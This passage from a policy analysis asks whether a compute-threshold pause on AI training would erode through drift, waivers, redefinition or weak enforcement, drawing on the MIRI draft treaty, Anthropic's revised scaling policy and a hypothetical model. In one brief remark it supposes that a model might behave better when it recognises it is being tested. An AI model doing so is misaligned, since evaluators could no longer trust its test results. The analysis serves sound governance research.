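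Rules can make exceptions burdensome in several ways. Under the original world trade rules, a country that used the escape clause had to compensate its trading partners or accept retaliation. Under the Montreal Protocol, growers who wanted methyl bromide had to prove their need again for almost every year of use.

Escape is easier in trade than it would be under a compute limit, for two reasons. Trade recovers once a government removes a tariff, but a government cannot reliably take back a model it trained during a suspension. And if partners retaliated in kind, by training large models of their own, they would increase the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. They would instead have to seek other compensation, such as money, surrendered chips or wider inspection rights, and collect it before the run began.

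### Four questions about a relaxation

An outsider can ask four questions to tell justified relaxation from erosion. Did anyone publish new evidence on the risk before the decision? Did the decision-maker gain from loosening the rule? Could the same procedure have tightened it? Did officials announce the change and give others a chance to challenge it?

Whether a regulator gains from loosening a rule affects how much outsiders can learn from its decision. In a simple example, a danger is equally likely to be small or large. A disinterested regulator loosens the rule 90% of the time if the danger is small and 10% of the time if it is large, so a relaxation raises the chance that the danger is small from 50% to 90%. A regulator that profits from loosening might do so 95% of the time if the danger is small and 70% if it is large. Its relaxation raises that chance only to 58%, so outsiders need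 to see the evidence for themselves.

The question about tightening is there to catch procedures that can only loosen a restriction. The official definitions of gain-of-function research, by contrast, moved in both directions.

| Question | Recombinant DNA, 1979 to 1982 | ISSCR guidelines, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Was there new published evidence on the risk? | Yes, strongest for K-12 | On feasibility and benefits, not on the moral objection |
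| Did the decision-maker gain? | Partly, since the NIH funds the research and scientists filled much of the committee | Yes, the society represents the scientists |
| Could the rule have tightened? | Yes, under the 1979 procedure | Yes, and parts of it did |
| Was the change announced and open to challenge? | Yes, before each decision | Announced, but public debate was to come afterwards |

The relaxations of the DNA rules were mostly a result of learning from evidence. Wright's criticism applies most strongly to the first relaxation, because the committee had few outsiders at the time and the polyoma results had not yet appeared. The embryo change looks less justified by evidence, but it openly removed a prohibition, so it was not erosion in the strict sense either.

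### A compute limit raised after good results

Suppose a pause forbids training above 10^25 FLOP, and after two years the authority proposes to raise the limit to 10^26. Independent testers have examined 40 models trained just under the current limit and found no dangerous capabilities. The authority publishes the results, invites objections for 90 days, and has the legal power to lower the limit again.

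This proposal does well on procedure. Whether the authority would gain depends on who appoints it and whether companies' fees fund it, but the companies themselves would profit a great deal.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds. If 7% of such models were dangerous, testers would still find none in a sample of 40 about one time in twenty. The sample also contains no model trained with ten times as much computation, which the new limit would allow. The NIH began with K-12, the strain that scientists knew best, and it was the same organism after the decision as before. A larger AI model is new, and tests of smaller ones can only suggest how it will behave. It also matters whether the tested models were unable to do harm or only refused, because further training can remove a refusal. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test.

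Drift makes the step larger than it looks. At g = 3, two years of better methods have already multiplied what the old limit allows by nine, so raising the limit tenfold would allow 90 times what lawmakers originally accepted. A rise to 2 × 10^25, followed by new tests, would be much easier to defend as learning from evidence.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

The test works poorly for limits that rest on a moral judgement. No experiment could show that the 14-day line was set too early, because the people who support it mostly do not claim that a 15-day embryo is a hazard. Such a limit may change because scientists see greater benefits or voters change their minds. Either can be a legitimate reason to change it, though neither is new evidence about risk.

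Secret evidence can also make it hard for outsiders to tell justified relaxation from erosion. Officials who decide by classified tests, as the American government now does for its most advanced models, might have excellent reasons to loosen a rule but be unable to publish them.

Three of the four questions don't apply to drift, because nobody decides anything. Better training methods might loosen a cap at the rate that growing safety knowledge would justify, but only by luck. One can still ask whether officials reviewed the cap, deliberately left it unchanged and published their reasons.

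The answers can also conflict, and the test has no rule for weighing them. Published evidence probably deserves the most weight, because outsiders can check it even when an interested party produced it. For example, the EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties was open to challenge but rested on administrative delays, so by this test it was a political choice rather than learning from evidence.

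## Would a pause set by a compute limit erode? The argument, the objections and the safeguards

Five claims together make the case that a compute-threshold pause would lose much of its effect while it stayed in force:

1. Some companies and governments keep a strong motive to weaken it.
2. They find it easier to weaken the pause quietly than to repeal it.
3. The pause has parts that they can weaken quietly.
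4. Other people struggle to notice the weakening or to undo it.
5. Nobody reliably restores what the pause has lost.

No government has tried such a pause, so the evidence for each claim comes from other restrictions, existing compute thresholds and draft texts. Weakening through drift depends on fewer of these claims than weakening through waivers, redefinition or poor enforcement, which rely much more on people who want them. As long as AI research continues, a fixed cap loosens unless somebody lowers it, even if everyone obeys it and nobody lobbies against it.

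The motive to weaken the limit would probably last. Companies would own chips they could not use as planned, and Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI among the obstacles to restraint that would be difficult to reverse. The best objection is that companies race mainly because their rivals do, so a pause that bound every rival would remove much of the pressure. This is partly right, but a company could still gain a large lead by being the only one with a waiver. Wide membership is the safeguard aimed at this motive. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Wide membership would, however, require rival states to admit each other's inspectors.

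### When repeal is easy

Opponents of a rule need to weaken it quietly only if they can't get it changed openly, and whether they can depends on who made the rule. It took only a president's signature to end Executive Order 14110, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls the first "living example" of a compute threshold. A company can drop its own rules even more easily.

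Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, shows how a commitment to pause can erode. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the first version, from 2023, matched capability levels with required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards for the next level in place before reaching it. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that text with version 3.0 and dropped the promise, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors".

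Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic called the move from an unconditional to a conditional commitment "massive" and argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have said so in the original. The 2023 text did allow looser restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless bad actor, and a footnote added in 2024 allowed lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards.

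Anthropic published the new text openly, so this was not erosion. Because the policy kept its name, though, anyone who checked only whether Anthropic still had a Responsible Scaling Policy would have seen no change. The company had issued four more versions by 8 July 2026, according to the changelog in the July edition. One of them tightened oversight. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's page on the policy. California's SB 53 also lets a large developer rewrite its safety framework, but requires it to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

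OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause covers safeguards, not a halt in training. It works like an escape clause in a trade agreement, except that OpenAI faces no penalty for using it and judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

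The claim that quiet weakening is easier than repeal therefore fails for a pause that rests on one company or one president. It is more plausible for a statute or treaty. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force if they had credible evidence that the departing state was working towards superintelligence.

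Changing MIRI's agreement would be much easier than leaving it. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees, and the Council initially has two members, the United States and China. Other signatories can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they cannot vote on amendments. Under the agreement, the leaders of the United States and China could end the pause at a summit.

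Lawmakers could make open repeal harder by letting officials tighten the limit alone but requiring a legislative vote to loosen it. If the original limit turned out to be too strict, this rule could delay fixing it. The NIH's first DNA guidelines barely changed for two and a half years after their administrators knew they needed revision, and a divided legislature could take longer.

### The parts that could give way

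MIRI's draft is detailed enough to check for weak points. It sets up a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, to run the agreement day to day. The Executive Council, which decides by consensus, appoints the Director-General and adopts the budget. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

| Provision | Who applies or changes it | How it could loosen |
|---|---|---|
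| Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, and on further training above 10^23 for models that predate the agreement | Technical body, subject to veto | The numbers stay fixed while methods improve |
| Carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities "deemed safe" | Technical body, with the Director-General judging safety, subject to veto | More activities qualify |
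| Limits on AI research | A research division of the technical body | Officials read the definitions narrowly |
| List of approved training techniques | Technical body, subject to veto | The list grows |
| Budget | Executive Council, by consensus | One government refuses to agree on enough money |

The counting rule closes one gap well, because a developer can't get below the limit by choosing a different number format. Chips can do arithmetic in different formats, and they process shorter numbers faster. The agreement counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in a 16-bit format, whichever is higher. If equivalence goes by the number of bits, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers counts as 1.2 × 10^24, which is illegal. A run of 1.2 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers is also illegal, because the actual count is higher than the 16-bit equivalent of 6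 × 10^23.

The definitions are weaker on what to count. The definition of a training run covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not mention the computation that produces synthetic data. That computation made up over a fifth of the cumulative count in the invented project in the section on redefinition. The training articles also don't state whether successive runs on one model add up. If runs don't add up, an old model could receive ten rounds of further training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, or 9 × 10^23 in total, which is nine times the limit for a single round.

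American and Chinese inspectors must approve every run above 10^22 in writing, so they could refuse the third or fourth round. The limit would therefore erode by this route only if officials from both countries began to accept a new reading of the rules, a process known as conversion.

The research limits cover methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop such systems, but they put no number on either term. The research division interprets these terms, sorts restricted work into banned and monitored categories, and can move the boundary between them. If its staff came to think that a 30% reduction in computation was not dramatic, researchers could make three such reductions in a row and cut the requirement by about two-thirds.

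Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 may use only techniques on the approved list, so developers cannot use a new method there until the technical body adds it. This would considerably slow drift under the cap. If the body fails to update the list, the rule stays strict, whereas a fixed cap becomes looser if it is not updated.

The best reason to doubt that these parts would weaken is that the United States and China would be watching each other. China would have little reason to approve an exemption that gave an American company a lead, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that a consensus rule can keep waivers to one. But the two governments might trade approvals, or both might want the same exemption. If hospitals in both countries asked for a better diagnostic model, or both armies wanted stronger cyber defences, a rule requiring both governments' consent would offer little protection.

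A pause also needs some of this flexibility, because a ban with no relief for hard cases, such as medical work, might not last.

One safeguard is to define the rule by its purpose, for example by counting all computation that raised a model's capabilities towards the limit unless the law excludes it. The MIRI draft treats intent similarly, presuming that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Purpose-based wording covers new training methods, but it gives officials more to interpret. Mahoney and Thelen would therefore expect more conversion, and a later official could use the same wording to loosen the rule. Developers would also be less sure what is legal, so they might avoid harmless work. A list of examples that officials may add to but not shorten would limit both problems.

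The obvious safeguards for waivers are an end date, a public record and a yearly ceiling on the total computation they allow. The ceiling would give applicants a reason to oppose each other's waivers, much as larger refiners began to oppose waivers once the EPA proposed to shift the waived obligations onto them. Defence ministries would object to the public record, and companies would complain that it reveals their plans. Officials might also treat the ceiling as a target and release the full amount every year because it was available.

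### Would anyone notice?

Officials can measure computation, and the world would probably watch a pause on AI more closely than it watched exemptions for small refineries. Rival governments would use their intelligence services to monitor it, and researchers already publish estimates of how much computation it took to train leading models.

How much they would see depends on the size of the cap. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 chips as powerful as an H100 are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Under the assumptions in the section on enforcement, a 100-day run at 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 chips, which intelligence services could probably find. A run at 10^24 needs 290, and might escape notice.

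Counting computation also reveals only violations of the cap. Detecting drift requires testing what models trained under the cap can do. Anyone can run such tests on models that companies release, and rising scores would be hard to miss. Officials would have to test the models that a company or an army keeps for itself.

The MIRI draft lets the technical body test models trained within the limits to decide whether the limits should change. The body keeps detailed results secret by default, though the Director-General may publish them to reduce the chance of human extinction. The secrecy is reasonable because the results could show developers which methods work best, but it leaves the people who run the pause to judge whether it is eroding. The draft still gives insiders a way to speak out by protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, voiding contracts that would silence them and offering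 them asylum.

Whether the damage can be undone depends on what has been lost. Barnett rates the political obstacles as mostly reversible, including companies' influence over governments, states' refusal to accept inspections and weak enforcement. He rates the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A new government could double the inspectorate within a few years, but it could not remove a model that someone had trained while the inspectorate was weak. The claim that the damage is hard to undo is therefore strongest in the cases that matter most to supporters of a pause.

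Independent review is the safeguard for this problem. A body that does not run the pause could estimate c, w and p every year and publish the figures with its reasons. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) supports sharing this kind of work. It questioned 166 experts in 2024, who generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wants qualified third parties, either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises, to test models above a compute threshold. He also asks for protection against political favouritism when officials decide which models to block.

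Reviewers would need access to training logs and secret facilities, and each person given access could leak secrets. Few people have the skills to do the reviews, and many of them work for the companies under review or hope to. Even if reviewers notice erosion, that may achieve little. Anyone can look up the American minimum wage, and Japan reported its research whaling for decades, but public information did not lead to a quick fix in either case.

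### Who lowers the number?

The obvious objection is that a government can lower the threshold. Two existing laws and the MIRI draft allow changes to their thresholds, but these powers differ considerably in practice.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 figure by delegated act, a procedure that Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend as a model because it does not need the full approval of Parliament. A change adopted by the Commission takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Opponents of an update would therefore need a majority to block it, whereas under an ordinary statute they only need to prevent a majority in favour. This removes much of what makes drift likely in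 Hacker's account, provided the Commission wants to act. The Commission does not appear to have used the power to change the figure so far, and some experts want it to raise the number.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider each year whether the law's definitions, including the 10^26 compute threshold, still fit the technology, and to send recommendations to the legislature. The first are due by 1 January 2027. These yearly reports make neglecting the threshold harder to excuse, but changing it still takes a bill passed by both chambers and signed by the governor.

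In the MIRI draft, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the Executive Council's approval, and either the United States or China can block that. The consensus rule protects against short-term pressure to relax the limits, as Scher and colleagues argue, but it also lets one government block a reduction.

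| Text | Who can change the number | If they do nothing or cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Stays at 10^25 |
| SB 53 | Legislature and governor, after yearly advice | Stays at 10^26 |
| MIRI draft | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Stays at 10^24, or returns to it after 30 days |

In every row, the number stays the same if nobody acts, and for a pause that means the rule loosens. Delay is a further problem for anything that needs a legislature. Amodei wrote in the same June essay that Congress can take several years to act, and that policymakers' first steps were already at least a year behind AI. At g = 3, a year's delay triples what a cap allows.

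Scher and colleagues rely on two other defences against drift, a low starting threshold and limits on research. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the thresholds are conservative because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. The research limits are meant to bring g down towards 1. If they worked perfectly, the threshold would hardly need to change, but if they failed, either member of the Council could still block the reduction needed to compensate.

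The law could instead lower the cap automatically, for example to a third of its level each year (about 9% a month), unless the authority published evidence that methods had improved more slowly and voted to stop the cut. If no one acted, the cap would keep falling, and opponents would have to act in public to prevent that. The Montreal Protocol's members could tighten limits quickly, but they still had to agree each time.

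A schedule needs an estimate of g, and published estimates run from about 2× to 60× or more a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad capability tests to recalibrate the cap. When a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best, the authority would lower the cap in proportion. If the best earlier model needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a new one needs 2 × 10^24, the cap would fall fourfold. But developers would face a lower cap if they revealed efficiency gains, so they might keep their best methods out of the tested models. The authority would then underestimate progress.

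Lowering the cap also can't go on for long. Starting from 10^24, threefold yearly cuts would bring it down to 10^22 in a little over four years. At g = 10, it would have to reach that level in two years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that would escape monitoring under their draft, could complete a run of 10^22 in about a week. They consider leaving such clusters unmonitored tolerable at 10^24 because a run of that size would take about two years. Once the cap reached 10^22, inspectors would have to look for clusters that cost about $500,000 in 2025, and there would be far more of them. Scheduled cuts therefore give safety research time to progress and research limits time to take hold, but they cannot sustain a pause for decades by themselves.

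Enforcement needs its own protection against neglect. Instead of relying on industry fees, a government could pay ten years of inspectors' salaries into a trust on the day the pause begins. Congress has taken back money it promised for several years, so a trust that the legislature could empty would give only partial protection. But if the legislature could not empty it, an agency with intrusive powers would be beyond the ordinary control of elected politicians, and some voters would reasonably object. Under the MIRI draft, the budget would instead come from contributions by the Council's members, who would also set its size and decide how to share it.

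### Does closing the quiet routes invite repeal?

If opponents of a pause choose between weakening it quietly and attacking it openly according to which is easier, closing the quiet routes should lead some of them to seek repeal in the legislature. A pause with a falling compute cap, few waivers and well-paid inspectors would hurt its opponents more each year, and they could get relief only by ending it.

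The Responsible Scaling Policy gives this worry some support. Its promise to pause was strict, apart from the exceptions for reckless conduct by others, and Anthropic dropped the promise outright when it judged that keeping it unilaterally no longer made sense. Japan left the whaling convention five years after the International Court of Justice ruled against its research programme. But the United States stayed in the Montreal Protocol even though its growers' exemption for methyl bromide shrank and was scrutinised every year. Those growers had substitutes, which a developer who wants a much larger model may not have.

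Repeal has an advantage over erosion even for people who support a pause, because other governments can see it and know they have to respond. A pause that has quietly stopped working gives everyone false reassurance. But repeal could also be more abrupt. If better methods and idle chips had accumulated for three years, developers could use them all at once, whereas a slowly loosening cap would have released the same capabilities in steps that testers could examine. The danger would be greatest if the pause had kept developers from using better methods but not from inventing them.

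A reasonable design might guard against weakening that nobody decides on, such as through drift or unfilled posts, while keeping deliberate suspension possible but difficult. An authority could suspend the limit for a named purpose and a fixed period, after a public vote and with compensation settled in advance, such as wider inspection rights for the other members. Published conditions for ending the pause would also help by giving opponents a goal other than repeal. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including strong controls on misuse and a research field with years of success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but leave the details open. A precise list would be easier to trust, although it would also be easier to satisfy formally without achieving its purpose.

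Use of the exit might become routine, as refinery waivers did. The penalty for using it would have to be high enough to discourage ordinary use, but low enough that a government in real difficulty would accept it instead of leaving the pause. Nobody has good data for setting such a penalty for AI.

### Two hypothetical pauses over three years

This illustration applies the formula c × (1 − w) × p to two pauses that start with the same cap of 10^25 FLOP. All its figures are invented, and it is not a forecast.

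Suppose that without a pause developers would train models whose capabilities take between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP to reach with the methods available at the start. Suppose also that these runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many fall between 10^25 and 10^26 as between 10^26 and 10^27. The pause aims to stop all of them, and at the start its definition covers all of them. Better methods then divide the computation each run needs by g every year, while the law divides the cap by s. The share still covered after t years, as long as g is larger than s, is

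c = 1 − t × log10(g/s) / 2

and it is zero once the formula gives a negative number. The 2 is there because the runs span two powers of ten. Methods improve fourfold a year in this example. The first pause has a fixed cap, so s = 1. The drafters of the second expected threefold progress and wrote in threefold yearly cuts, so s = 3.

The first pause also has waivers with no end dates or ceiling, and an inspectorate on a flat yearly budget. The second has published waivers that expire and are subject to a ceiling, and its inspectorate's funding is protected. The second pause's compliance rate still falls, because a lower cap means inspectors have to find more clusters, including smaller ones.

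| Pause | Time | c | w | p | Effective stringency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Start | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without safeguards | After 1 year | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Without safeguards | After 2 years | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Without safeguards | After 3 years | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| With safeguards | After 1 year | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| With safeguards | After 2 years | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
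| With safeguards | After 3 years | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Most of the difference comes from the yearly cuts to the cap. With those cuts and no other safeguard, the first pause would still stop 52% of the targeted runs after three years, assuming waivers and compliance stayed as shown in the table. With every safeguard except the cuts, it would stop 8%.

These results depend heavily on g. At g = 10, the fixed cap covers none of the runs after two years, and the pause with safeguards stops only 18% of them after three. If a pause cut progress to 9% a year, the rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' scale-independent improvements, the fixed cap would still cover 94% of the runs after three years. Waivers and weak enforcement would then cause most of the erosion, and the first pause would stop 60% of the runs. The second pause, with safeguards, would stop 83%, but its cap would have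 fallen to 1/27 of its starting level when a cut of less than a quarter was enough, so the law would forbid much harmless work.

The compliance rates for the second pause are also optimistic. After three years its cap is 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which a developer could exceed in 100 days with a little over 100 chips, close to the size at which Scher and colleagues expect clusters to become difficult to find. A pause that stops 67% of the targeted runs also lets a third of them through, which is too many for anyone who thinks a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

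The table assumes that both pauses stay in force. Multiplying each pause's stringency by its chance of surviving accounts for repeal. If the first pause were certain to survive and the safeguards made repeal of the second more likely, the second would still stop more runs on average after one year unless its chance of repeal by then exceeded about 29%. This break-even chance rises to about 61% after two years and about 91% after three. A government that adopted the safeguards would therefore need to worry most about repeal in the first year, when a fixed cap has not yet loosened much.
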